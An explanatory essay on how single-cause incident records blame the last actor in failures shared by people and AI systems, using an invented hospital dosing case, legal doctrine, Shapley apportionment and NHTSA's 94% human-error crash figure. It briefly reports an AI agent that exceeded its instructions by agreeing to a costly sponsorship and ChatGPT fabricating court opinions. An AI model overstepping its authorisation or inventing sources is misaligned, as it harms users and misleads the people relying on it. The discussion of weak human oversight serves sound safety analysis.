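# Blaming the last actor: how failures shared by people and AI systems are classified

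## What it means to code only the last actor

Hospitals, airlines, road-safety agencies and software companies keep records of failures, and many of those records name a cause. When a person and a machine shared the work, naming the cause often means choosing between them. When people later add up the records, these choices affect their conclusions about whether humans or machines fail more often and how much harm automation would prevent.

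In an invented case, a hospital uses an AI system to recommend drug doses. A patient weighs 154 pounds (70 kilograms), but the admission form has no field for the unit, and the system treats the number as kilograms. It recommends a dose 2.2 times too large. A pharmacist whose screen shows the dose but not the weight approves the recommendation, and the patient has a serious bleed. The hospital's report form allows only one cause, either "staff error" or "system error". The safety officer ticks "staff error" because the pharmacist could have stopped the dose and did not.

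That box is a **single-cause field**, a database field that accepts only one responsible party or one cause per incident. The officer filled it in using a **last-actor rule**, which assigns an incident to the party whose failure came last before the harm. The field keeps the form short, and two officers who follow the rule will usually agree. The entry is also true, as long as readers take it to mean only that the last failure before the harm was a staff member's. It becomes misleading when somebody adds up a year of such forms and reports that staff cause most of the hospital's dosing accidents. **Last-actor attribution bias** is the distortion that arises when readers take last-actor codes as measures of who causes failures. The name is a descriptive label, not an established term, and related work uses other terms. Lawyers write about proximate cause, and accident investigators write about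 pilot error. A US crash survey refers to the "critical reason" for a crash, and the researcher Madeleine Elish describes the "moral crumple zone", a human operator who absorbs blame for a system they barely controlled.

The pharmacist belongs to an **oversight loop**, an arrangement in which a person reviews, monitors or can override what an AI system does. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts such loops by how far the person's answer can change the result. In "trivial monitoring" the person can only let the machine proceed or halt it. In "endpoint action" the machine does its work and then gives the person one real choice, which settles the outcome. In "involved interaction" the person and machine pass the task back and forth. In the paper's example, a route planner may offer a driver one route to accept or refuse, offer several to pick from, or involve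 the driver from the start in deciding where and when to travel. The pharmacist could only approve or refuse, so she was a trivial monitor in this sense, however serious the consequences of her answer.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that these arrangements carry an unavoidable trade-off. As a person takes a larger part in the computation, they can better understand and correct the machine, but it becomes harder to say afterwards whose contribution did the damage. Their contribution is easiest to identify when it is a single approval, given at a known time and under a known name. This is a problem for the last-actor rule, because it gives its clearest answers where the reviewer had the least power and the least information. Where no dose reaches a patient without approval, a reviewer has approved every recommendation that causes harm, so coders who follow the rule will attribute all of these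 harms to the reviewer, however often the machine errs.

### Three questions in one box

"Cause of incident" covers at least three questions: what produced the harm (causation), who should answer for it by paying, apologising or losing a licence (responsibility), and what change would stop the next one (prevention). These questions can have different answers even in a small case. Suppose the pharmacist had ignored a standing instruction to look up the weight. She would bear a good share of the responsibility, but the easiest way to prevent another incident might still be to add a unit field to the admission form, whose designer nobody would think of punishing. Or suppose the weight lay behind three menus and she had twenty seconds for each order. Her approval would have contributed to the harm just as much, but few people would want to discipline her for it.

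Lawyers start with the but-for test for causation. *Proximate Cause Explained* (Knobe and Shapiro, 2021) gives the traditional version, in which X is a factual cause of Y if Y would not have occurred but for X. The patient would have had the right dose if the form had recorded the unit, if the software had queried an unlikely weight, or if the pharmacist had refused. All three failures are therefore factual causes. The test does not depend on the order of events, and it does not rank causes.

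Courts also don't insist on a single responsible party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the ordinary situation, in which several factors were each necessary for the harm and only together sufficient, and notes that the law commonly holds each wrongdoer liable for all of it. The but-for test is known to fail when two faults would each have been enough alone, such as two separate overdoses that would each have been fatal. Neither fault was necessary, so neither counts as a cause under the test, but courts hold both parties liable anyway.

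### Close enough to count

The larger difficulty with but-for causes is that every harm has too many. The doctor who delivered a future poisoner as a baby is a but-for cause of the poisoning. The law shortens the list by looking for the **proximate cause**, the cause that a court or an investigator treats as close enough to the harm to count. Lawyers have disagreed for well over a century about what "close" means. Formalists hold that closeness is a fact about the world, while realists hold that judges decide who ought to pay and then call that party's act the proximate cause. Knobe and Shapiro take a position between the two, drawing on experiments about how ordinary people judge causes. They argue that people first judge whether an act was wrong, that this judgment affects whether they see the act as the cause, and that the causal judgment then affects their view of liability. If this is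 right, a safety officer who ticks "staff error" may sincerely believe that the tick records a plain fact about causes, when a judgment of wrongdoing has already influenced it.

The last-actor rule has a precedent in Francis Bacon's maxim that the law looks to the proximate cause and not the remote one. Abrams (2023) defends a version of the maxim in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*. If one person leaves a knife on a desk and another uses it to stab somebody, the stabbing is the more proximate cause because leaving the knife led to the injury through the stabbing. On this view, a court should trace back from the injury, cause by cause, and stop when it has found parties who can bear all of the responsibility. The court therefore starts with the last actor, but stops there only if that person can bear all of it. A last-actor rule stops there without checking, and it is far from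 clear that the pharmacist can bear all of the responsibility when a machine calculated the dose and a screen hid the weight.

In law, a later person's "intervening act" can break the causal chain between an earlier party and the harm, but only under strict conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the later person must act voluntarily, independently of any motive the earlier party supplied, and with great culpability, which usually means intention, sometimes recklessness, but not mere negligence. Knobe and Shapiro cite two old cases about cities that had left dangerous excavations. The court still counted the city as a cause of the harm when somebody carelessly forced the plaintiff into the ditch, but not when somebody pushed the plaintiff in on purpose. A pharmacist who approves a bad dose in haste, because the system recommended it, looks much more like the careless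 case. On these principles, her approval would not by itself remove the hospital or the software's maker from the causal chain, whereas the last-actor rule removes both.

Courts differ over how far back in a chain of causes liability can reach. Abrams recounts a 2015 crash in which a driver doing 107 miles per hour, while using a Snapchat filter that recorded her speed, hit another car and severely injured the man in it. The trial court dismissed his claim against Snapchat, partly because the driver's own conduct had broken the causal chain. The Georgia Supreme Court sent the case back so that a factfinder could decide whether the company should have foreseen harm from its design. In 1995, the Texas Supreme Court had ruled for the manufacturer of a pump that caught fire at a Texaco plant. An employee had taken an unsafe short cut after the fire was out, slipped on ground still wet from the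 firefighting, and sued the manufacturer. The court thought the pump too remote from her fall. Such decisions depend on details that a box with two options cannot record. Abungu (2026), who writes on how such tests should apply to AI agents, wants simpler and more plaintiff-friendly rules about who owes a duty of care, but would keep the close study of facts at the proximate-cause stage so that liability does not spread too far.

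### The last clear chance

The legal doctrine that most resembles the last-actor rule began as an exception that judges made to the old law of contributory negligence, which they found harsh. Under that law, injured people recovered nothing if their own carelessness had contributed to the harm. In an English case of 1842, a man had left his fettered donkey by the roadside, and a wagon came along too fast and killed it. The owner had been careless, but he recovered his loss because the driver could still have avoided the donkey.

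North Carolina still applies the last clear chance doctrine. The N.C. Pattern Jury Instructions' *Last Clear Chance* (2020) require plaintiffs to prove that they negligently got into a peril they could not escape by reasonable care; that the defendant knew of the peril or should have discovered it; that the defendant had the time and means to avoid the injury but did not take reasonable care to do so; and that this failure proximately caused the injury. The last-actor rule has no "time and means" requirement. In North Carolina, defendants also cannot excuse themselves by saying they lacked means they should have had. A note to the instruction quotes an 1896 railway case in which the court reasoned that if a headlight would have let the crew see the victim in time to stop, the failure to fit one counted against the company as its last clear chance. By that reasoning, a hospital that gave its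 pharmacist a screen that did not show the weight could hardly argue that she had no way of knowing.

The parallel is imperfect, since the doctrine settled claims between a careless victim and the person who injured him, while the hospital form has to divide blame between parties who together injured someone else. But the way the doctrine ended in California is directly relevant to forms that accept only one cause. Nga Li had turned left across oncoming traffic in Los Angeles, and a taxi travelling at an unsafe speed through a yellow light had hit her car. The trial judge found that her own negligence barred her claim. In *Li v. Yellow Cab Co* (1975), a majority of the Supreme Court of California replaced that rule with one that reduces damages in proportion to the injured person's share of the negligence, and abolished last clear chance. Last clear chance had softened an all-or-nothing rule,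 and once courts could divide the loss, it would only have given some plaintiffs a windfall. A single-cause field is also all-or-nothing, and the last-actor rule is one way of coping with it. A form that accepted several causes would have less need of the rule. However, the court admitted that assigning a percentage to each party's negligence is easy in theory but can be perplexing "in the face of hard facts".

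### What would prevent the next one

A court deals mainly with harm that has already happened. A safety department also has to work out what will go wrong next, and the last failure in the sequence is often a poor guide to that. A **latent condition** is a weakness in design, training or management that lies dormant until other events expose it. The admission form without a unit and the pharmacist's screen are both examples. Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, explain that a single flaw in a training programme can lead to many different mistakes at the front line, so fixing it may prevent more harm than correcting any one of those mistakes. They add that analysts often look for a single cause, a pitfall known as "root cause seduction", and that it is not uncommon for an analysis to stop at human error. The psychologist James Reason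 called the underlying habit the "person approach". *It is time to talk about people*, a paper on healthcare, describes this approach as blaming whoever is most closely linked to the error, while his "system approach" considers the many other factors that contributed.

**Automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is another reason to look for causes beyond the reviewer. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* cites a 2016 experiment in which every participant in a simulated fire followed a guide robot that had malfunctioned earlier, instead of taking a clearly marked safe route. Telling people to be more careful is a weak remedy for this bias, and in some jobs no amount of care would help. Htin points out that if a hospital buys a diagnostic tool because it detects patterns in scans that the human eye cannot see, asking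 a clinician to verify its findings demands more than the clinician's senses allow.

### When the machine comes last

The rule counted the shared failure in the hospital as a human one because a person acted last. It can also err in the other direction, because AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps and choose their own tools, often act after the person has finished giving instructions. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A last-actor code would record a failure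 of the AI, which did exceed its instructions. It would omit any part that a loosely worded request played, and the lack of a step requiring the agent to show him the price before agreeing to it.

Yao also discusses *Mata v. Avianca*, where the lawyers acted last. ChatGPT made up judicial opinions, and the lawyers cited them in a brief. The court found that the lawyers had abandoned their role as gatekeepers and kept defending the citations after others questioned them. Coding only the last actor attributes the failure to the lawyers, which is hard to dispute as a judgment of responsibility but leaves out ChatGPT's part in causing it. Yao applies these descriptions to stages of an interaction rather than whole incidents, and would have courts use the log to find where the work departed from what the person had authorised, which need not be at the first or last step.

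Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section still lets them present evidence of the comparative fault of any other person or entity, so a developer can argue that the reviewer should have caught the mistake.

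## One review process counted under five rules

To judge what a year of "staff error" forms is worth, the hospital has to look at the errors that somebody caught as well as the ones that did harm. Suppose its AI system recommends 10,000 doses in a year, and that pharmacists may now change a dose as well as refuse it. (All the numbers are invented.) The system gets 500 doses wrong, an error rate *p* of 5%. The pharmacists miss 20% of those errors (*m*), so they correct 400 and let 100 through. They also replace 0.2% of the 9,500 correct doses with wrong ones (*q*), which adds 19. If every wrong dose that reaches a patient counts as one harm, the total for the year is 119. For *N* cases the general form is:

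harm = *N*[*pm* + (1 − *p*)*q*]

The term *pm* covers joint failures, in which the AI erred and the reviewer let the error through. The term (1 − *p*)*q* covers cases in which the AI was right and the reviewer introduced an error. There is no term for the AI failing alone, because no dose reaches a patient without a pharmacist's approval.

The table gives counts of these harms under five rules, then repeats the counts for an AI that errs one-tenth as often. Figures are rounded to whole harms.

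| Rule | AI (*p* = 5%, 119 harms) | Reviewer | AI (*p* = 0.5%, 30 harms) | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last actor | 0 | 119 | 0 | 30 |
| First failure | 100 | 19 | 10 | 20 |
| All contributors | 100 | 119 | 10 | 30 |
| Equal split of joint failures | 50 | 69 | 5 | 25 |
| Prevention (harms avoided if this party were perfect) | 99 | 119 | 10 | 30 |

In the top row, the reviewer's share is the whole expression divided by itself, so it is 100% for any *p*, *m* and *q* that produce some harm. The last-actor share therefore can't be used to judge the quality of the AI.

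A **first-failure rule** assigns each incident to the party whose failure came first in the recorded chain. It assigns the AI 100 of the 119 harms, or 84%. This share depends on *p*, but also on *m*. If the pharmacists missed 70% of the errors, the AI's count would rise from 100 to 350 even though the AI was no worse. A miss rate that high is plausible. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The AI's count also depends on where the record begins. The admission form without a unit came before the AI's mistake, so a record that started earlier would move some of the 100 harms to whoever designed the form.

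### Shares that add up to more than 100%

If every contributor is counted, the AI contributed to 84% of the harms and the reviewer to 100%, for a total of 184%. Epidemiologists have long been used to totals above 100%. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer: 12 cases per 100,000 person-years among people who both smoke and drink, 3 among those who only drink, and 4 among those who only smoke. Without smoking, the 12 would fall to 3, so 75% of the cases are attributable to smoking. Without alcohol, they would fall to 4, so 67% are attributable to alcohol. The two shares add up to 142% because cases that needed both habits are counted twice. With more causes, the total has "no upper limit".

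Subtracting the percentages for some causes from 100% doesn't show how much other causes contributed. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and objected that far less than 40% remained. Rothman and Greenland call the objection fallacious because it assumes that each case has a single cause. It is the same mistake to conclude from "reviewer, 119 of 119" that the AI caused none, or from the claim that human error causes 94% of road crashes that vehicles and roads cause only 6%.

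Shares can also add up to more than 100% because one cause works through another. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* gives the example of smoking, inactivity and poor diet, which lead to heart disease partly through obesity, cholesterol and blood pressure. In the hospital, the AI's error causes harm through the pharmacist's approval. Rothman and Greenland use a light switch to explain why people then name only the later cause. Most of us think of the switch as the only cause of a light coming on because it is usually the last part of the mechanism to act, and we forget the wiring and the bulb until the bulb burns out.

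A hospital that wants a total of 100% can give joint failures their own category instead of dividing them between the reviewer and the AI. The result is 84% joint, 16% reviewer alone, and 0% AI alone. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* takes a similar approach to disease, giving whole combinations of causes weights that sum to exactly 100%.

### Dividing the joint failures

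If each party must have its own figure, the usual tool is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. A party's Shapley value is the average extra harm its failure brings when the parties' failures are added one at a time, in every possible order. A wrong recommendation does no harm if the pharmacist catches it, and an inattentive approval does no harm if the dose was right. Whichever failure is added second therefore brings all of the harm, so each party is assigned half. The AI's count is *Npm*/2, or 50. The reviewer's is the other 50 plus the 19 wrong overrides.

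*Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) applies the method to lawsuits against several wrongdoers. If each act was necessary for the damage, all the wrongdoers pay the same amount. When the wrongs were committed in sequence, the first two parties still pay equal shares if the first act did no immediate damage. A wrong recommendation does no damage until somebody approves it, so the order of the two failures doesn't affect the split.

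Judges can depart from equal division by attaching weights, as Ferey and Dehez find an English court did in *Webb v Barclays Bank*. Mrs Webb, whose leg had been weakened by childhood polio, stumbled on the bank's forecourt, and doctors later negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank, her employer, settled her whole claim for £165,953 and sought a contribution from the hospital trust. The court held that the doctors' negligence had not ended the bank's responsibility. It charged the bank with all of the £53,945 for the fall and 25% of the £112,008 for the amputation, and the trust with the other 75%. A last-actor rule would have charged the trust with the full £112,008.

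Responsibility can be divided unequally because the parties differed in their power to prevent the harm. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) imagine two self-driving cars that meet at a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. Had they braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Their version of the Shapley value assigns 0.64 of the responsibility to the first car and 0.24 to the second, because the first was more likely to stop if it braked. The shares total 0.88 because there was a 0.12 chance of a crash even if both cars had braked.

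The same method works for a missed dosing error, if the AI could have got the dose right. Let *s* be the probability that a pharmacist doing everything properly would have caught the error. The pharmacist's share is then *s*/2 and the AI's is 1 − *s*/2, so the shares are equal when *s* is 1. If the screen hides the patient's weight and even the best check would catch only half of the errors, the pharmacists' share of the 100 joint failures falls from 50 to 25.

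These are shares of causation, and blame may depend on other things. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, show that the Shapley value is the only way to divide a group's blame among its members that satisfies a set of conditions they find desirable. But in their account, the group's blame shrinks as the burden of avoiding the harm grows. The plain equal split ignores this burden, so it treats a pharmacist with twenty seconds per order like one with ten minutes. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) repeats another objection, that the method may assign more blame to agents simply because they contribute more to the task.

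### What each repair would prevent

The shares so far all concern past harm. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) defines forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility separately and computes a Shapley value for each.

With a perfect AI, the hospital would still have 20 harms. (The figure is 20, not 19, because the pharmacists would have 500 more correct doses to spoil.) With perfect reviewers it would have none. Perfecting the AI would therefore prevent 99 harms and perfecting the reviewers 119. These add up to 218, more than the 119 harms that occurred, because either repair would prevent the joint failures. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) describes the same pattern in a hypothetical cohort of 1,000 people exposed to both smoking and asbestos, 35 of whom get lung cancer. Removing smoking would prevent 30 of the cases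 (86%) and removing asbestos 25 (71%, misprinted in the manuscript as 61%). These add up to more than 35 because 21 of the cases needed both exposures.

The number of harms a repair prevents also depends on what the hospital has already repaired. Perfecting the AI first prevents 99 harms and leaves 20 for better reviewing to prevent. If the hospital perfects the reviewers first, they prevent all 119 and a better AI adds nothing. In *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) address this problem for stroke by averaging each risk factor's effect over the possible orders of removal. Here the average is 49.5 harms for the AI and 69.5 for the reviewers, almost exactly what the equal split gives.

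Managers usually can't eliminate errors entirely, so they may care more about smaller improvements. Halving the AI's error rate would prevent 49.5 harms, and halving the reviewers' miss rate would prevent 50. The sensible choice is whichever costs less, which a manager can't learn from a column of "staff error" ticks.

The hospital could also abolish the review, in which case all 500 errors would reach patients. Reviewing reduces harm whenever the errors it removes outnumber those it adds:

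*p*(1 − *m*) > (1 − *p*)*q*

In the example, 400 corrections easily outweigh 19 bad overrides. Yet the last-actor count for the same year is 119 for humans and 0 for the AI, and a manager who removed the humans because of this count would more than quadruple the harm. Replacing them with an automated checker might be a good idea, but that depends on the checker's own *m* and *q*, which the count does not include either.

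### A better AI and a less watchful reviewer

If the AI improves tenfold, to 50 errors in 10,000, and the pharmacists work exactly as before, they miss 10 of these errors and spoil about 20 correct doses, for a total of 30 harms. On last-actor forms, human failures have fallen by three quarters, and the hospital may credit the pharmacists even though their work has not changed. Reviewing still helps, since there would be 50 harms without it, but the benefit is smaller. With these values of *m* and *q*, the benefit disappears once the AI makes fewer than about 25 errors in 10,000.

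The pharmacists' influence on the decisions shrinks too. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measure a person's causal responsibility as H(X|Y)/H(X), where H(X) is the uncertainty about the person's final choice and H(X|Y) is what remains once the machine's output is known. The ratio is 1 for somebody who ignores the machine and 0 for somebody who always follows it. Suppose each case is a choice between two equally common options and overrides are equally common in both directions. The pharmacists changed 419 decisions in the first year, which gives a ratio of about 0.25. With the better AI they change about 60, and the ratio drops to about 0.05, while the last-actor share stays at 100%. In two laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer found that their measure's predictions correlated strongly with what participants did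 and how responsible they felt. They conclude that a person working with a far more capable system will have little causal responsibility, even in a formally major role.

However, *m* probably wouldn't stay at 20%. People miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Experience doesn't eliminate the effect. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that radiologists missed more cancers in their clinic, where about 1% of cases were cancers during the study, than in a laboratory session where cancers were common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as hard to mitigate.

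Adding reviewers may not help much either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average. A majority vote of seven students did worse than a single student, as one would expect when each voter is wrong about the cancerous images more often than right.

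If *m* rose to 50% with the better AI, the hospital would have 45 harms, only slightly fewer than the 50 with no review. If *m* rose above about 60%, review would cause more harm than it prevented. But Epping and colleagues also found fewer false alarms when targets were rare, so *q* might fall and offset some of the added harm. These experiments looked at rare cancers, not rare machine errors, so how far their figures apply here is a guess.

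Reviewers may also check less because checking has stopped being worth their time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who weighs the minutes spent checking against the cost of an error that slips through. In his example, an error takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 to repair, or 600 to clean up later, and checking pays only while the AI's error rate exceeds 5/(600 − 10), about 0.85%. Above that threshold, the best policy lets errors through at a constant 0.85%, however good the AI is. Per 10,000 cases, 85 errors get through when the AI makes 500, and 85 still get through when it makes 100. When it makes 50, the worker stops checking and all 50 get through. The miss rate climbs from 17% to 85% to 100%, and the worker has behaved sensibly throughout. (The model has no wrong overrides.)

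Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked figures in briefs against company filings. When Lijo understated the drafting AI's error rate tenfold, the reviewer made seven fewer checks per brief, out of a possible nine. The share of briefs in which it missed an error rose from zero to 22.5%. The experiment had no human participants, so it supports the model's logic more than any prediction about pharmacists.

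### When an agent acts last

In a reversed version of the example, people write 10,000 instructions and an AI agent carries them out. 500 of the instructions contain a mistake. The agent fails to notice the mistake in 20% of those and botches 0.2% of the sound ones, so the total is again 119 failures. The table has the same numbers in each row, with the columns for people and AI swapped. The last-actor rule now assigns all 119 failures to the AI and none to the people, although the people made the first mistake in 100 of them.

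An organisation that does both kinds of work will therefore see its last-actor figures change when it moves work between people and AI. Suppose it handles 10,000 cases of each kind and records 119 human and 119 AI failures. It then moves 9,000 cases from human review to agents. The next year it records 12 human failures and 226 AI failures. A newspaper could report that AI failures had nearly doubled, although the error rates and total harm had not changed.

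If a person also had to approve the agent's log before anything took effect, every harm would again count as a human failure, even if that person never caught anything. Such checks can be weak. In the user studies behind *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who inspected an agent's steps missed small but impactful errors. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy.

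### What the last-actor rule is good for

The rule still has advantages. The last failure usually leaves a trace, while the first may be in a form that somebody designed years earlier. Coders can also agree on the last failure without deciding what would have happened otherwise. Decisive-error coding requires that judgment, because it looks for the earliest step in an agent's run whose correction would have made the run succeed. The last step is also a place where somebody could still have stopped the harm. In the example, all 119 harms passed the pharmacists, so a perfect check there would have prevented every one, including those whose origin nobody discovered. No improvement to the AI alone could have prevented them all.

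This justifies using last-actor codes to decide where to begin an investigation, whom to interview first, and which final checks let the most harm through. It can also justify spending money on the final check, once someone has established that the person doing it had the time and information to do better. It does not justify comparing the reliability of people and machines, forecasting what automation would prevent, or disciplining the person named. Chiodo and colleagues mention a stadium where two firearms got past an automated scanning system and the failure was attributed to "human error", although they think properly integrating the system could have prevented it. They sort failures into those of the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and outside pressures, and a single approved overdose can fit several of these categories.

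The hospital needs *p*, *m* and *q* to make the comparisons that last-actor codes cannot support. It cannot get these from incident forms, because the 400 corrected errors never became incidents. It would have to log every override and audit a random sample of doses, including ones that caused no trouble. The audit matters most if the hospital is considering dropping the review. By the standard calculation that Lijo uses, the hospital would need about 1,200 error-free audited recommendations before it could be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below 25 in 10,000, the point at which this review stops being a net benefit.

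## The claim that human error causes 94% of road crashes

The hospital's forms are invented, but the US agency that regulates vehicle safety has made a real count of the same kind. From July 2005 to December 2007, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sent researchers to the scenes of thousands of crashes. In an estimated 94% of them, the researchers recorded a driver's failure as the immediate reason the crash became unavoidable. Supporters of self-driving cars later commonly argued that if people cause 94% of crashes, cars without drivers should prevent about that many.

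Congress asked for the survey because the last on-scene study of crash causes, published in 1979, was out of date and covered only a small area of Indiana. According to NHTSA's *The National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), researchers stayed in contact with police and ambulance services so that they could arrive before anyone moved the vehicles and before the drivers' memories faded. A crash qualified only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, an ambulance had set out for it, the police were still there, and one of the first three vehicles was a passenger vehicle that needed a tow. Of the 6,949 crashes they investigated, 5,470 form a nationally representative sample. NHTSA weighted each of these by its chance of selection so that the sample represents about 2,189,000 crashes.

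### How investigators coded a crash

The coding scheme dates from 1972 and treats a crash as a simplified chain of events leading to the first injury or damage. In an invented example, a driver chatting to her passenger on a wet evening slows down and turns left at a junction where a hedge hides part of the road. An oncoming car, slightly over the speed limit, hits hers.

The researcher first records what the vehicle was doing before anything went wrong, which here was slowing down in its lane. The researcher then identifies the critical pre-crash event, the action or event that made the collision unavoidable for a driver of reasonable skill, which here is the turn. Turning or crossing at an intersection was the critical event in 36% of the crashes, and running off the edge of the road in 22%. Next, the researcher chooses the **critical reason**, the immediate reason for that event. For this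 driver it would probably be "inadequate surveillance", the code for drivers who failed to look, or looked and did not see. Finally, the researcher lists the associated factors, anything likely to have made the crash more probable. These would include the wet road, the hedge, the conversation and the other driver's speed.

A researcher could list several associated factors but normally assigned only one critical reason for the whole crash. When two cars collide, at most one driver gets the critical reason. About 69% of crashes involved more than one vehicle, according to Singh (2008), *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey Data Book*. Researchers assigned no critical reason to about 1.9 million of the 3.9 million drivers in the weighted sample, whatever those drivers had done wrong. NHTSA describes the critical reason as "often the last failure in the causal chain", which makes the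 coding close to a last-actor rule. The agency acknowledged in 2008 that choosing a single reason can be subjective.

The 94% figure comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015), NHTSA's short summary of the survey's results.

| Critical reason | Estimated crashes | Published share |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 2,046,000 | 94% (±2.2) of all crashes |
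| Vehicle | 44,000 | 2% (±0.7) of all crashes |
| Environment | 52,000 | 2% (±1.3) of all crashes |
| Unknown | 47,000 | 2% (±1.4) of all crashes |
| *Types of driver error:* | | |
| Recognition, such as distraction or not looking | 845,000 | 41% of driver errors |
| Decision, such as driving too fast for conditions | 684,000 | 33% of driver errors |
| Performance, such as overcorrecting | 210,000 | 11% of driver errors |
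| Non-performance, such as falling asleep | 145,000 | 7% of driver errors |
| Other | 162,000 | 8% of driver errors |

(The estimated numbers of crashes actually give 93.4% for drivers and about 10% for performance errors, slightly less than the published percentages.)

The 2% for vehicles is probably too low. The researchers only looked the vehicles over from the outside, so they mostly found visible faults, such as bad tyres, and NHTSA cautioned that the figures may not represent internal defects. Road design was the critical reason in an estimated 1,000 crashes, or about one in 2,000, which probably understates how often it matters. A junction with poor sight lines is a latent condition that may have been there for decades, and it can hardly ever be the *immediate* reason for a crash when somebody has just driven through it without looking properly.

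NHTSA states in its summary that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", or as an assignment of fault, and repeats the point separately for drivers, vehicles and the environment. The agency wanted the data mainly to help engineers design and evaluate crash-avoidance technology. Recording the last failure is sensible for that purpose, because a lane-departure warning has to work in the last moments before a crash, whatever went wrong earlier.

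### From critical reason to cause

Similar percentages circulated long before the 2015 summary. In *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes* (2013), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith collected the sources for the common claim that human error causes, at least in part, some 90% of crashes. Researchers in the Indiana study found that human error was a definite or probable cause of 90–93% of the incidents they examined. A British study from 1980 gave driver error, pedestrian error or impairment as the main contributory factor in 95%. These studies are better evidence than NHTSA's survey that drivers' mistakes matter, because the researchers were looking for causes. But, as in the hospital example, these percentages can overlap with those for other causes, such as bad roads or worn tyres.

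Smith also traced NHTSA officials' frequent claim that human error was the critical reason for 93% of crashes. The agency's 2008 report did not state the number, though readers could work it out from the totals, and Smith suspected that NHTSA had left it out on purpose. Several officials told him that they deliberately avoided talking about causation. He thought the 90% claim was a fine place to start a discussion of automation but that the discussion should not end there, partly because automation "shifts some error from driver to designer".

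After 2015, officials described the figure less carefully. In January 2018, Elaine Chao, then Transportation Secretary, told Fox Business that human error was to blame for 94% of accidents, according to Streetsblog USA. Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading* reports that her department and state agencies began saying that 94% of *serious* crashes were due to human error, often while promoting automated vehicles. NHTSA's page on automated vehicles, which Vice quoted, made the same claim and presented it as the "one critical and tragic fact" behind the vehicles' potential to save lives.

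By then the wording had changed from "critical reason" to "due to", and the crashes were being described as "serious". The second change was also wrong, because by Singh's figures about 52% of the crashes in the survey caused no injury or only a possible one, and 1.9% were fatal.

People have also used the figure against other safety measures. A resident of Weston, Maine, attached NHTSA's summary to testimony in favour of a state bill. He wrote that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%, and that no data suggest vehicle inspections make roads safer. The researchers whose survey he relied on had not inspected the vehicles properly.

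Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent federal body that investigates major transport accidents, made the most prominent objection. In January 2022 she told the Associated Press that the figure was inaccurate and dangerous, and that it relieved the Department of Transportation and everybody else except drivers of responsibility for safety. On Twitter she wrote that it helped road planners, engineers, carmakers, employers and politicians avoid blame. NHTSA replied that it would change the wording on its website.

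The 94% figure is a reasonable estimate of how often trained researchers would choose a driver-related code, and many of those codes describe things that drivers did, like taking their eyes off the road. Vice went too far in calling the statistic "made up". Homendy objected to what people concluded from it, and that objection holds even if the researchers coded every crash correctly.

### What removing the driver would remove

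Suppose, then, that the codes are all correct and that software replaces every driver. Let *h* be the share of crashes with a driver-related critical reason, *a* the fraction of these that the software would avoid, *b* the fraction of the remaining crashes it would avoid, and *n* the number of new crashes it would cause, as a share of the old total. Then:

reduction in crashes = *ha* + (1 − *h*)*b* − *n*

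The survey gives only *h*, which is about 0.94. Anyone who infers a 94% reduction from it is in effect assuming that the software avoids every crash with a driver-related reason (*a* = 1), avoids none of the others (*b* = 0), and never causes a crash (*n* = 0). The second assumption is too pessimistic, because software that slows down on ice might avoid some of the 26,000 crashes that researchers attributed to slick roads. So 94% is not strictly an upper limit.

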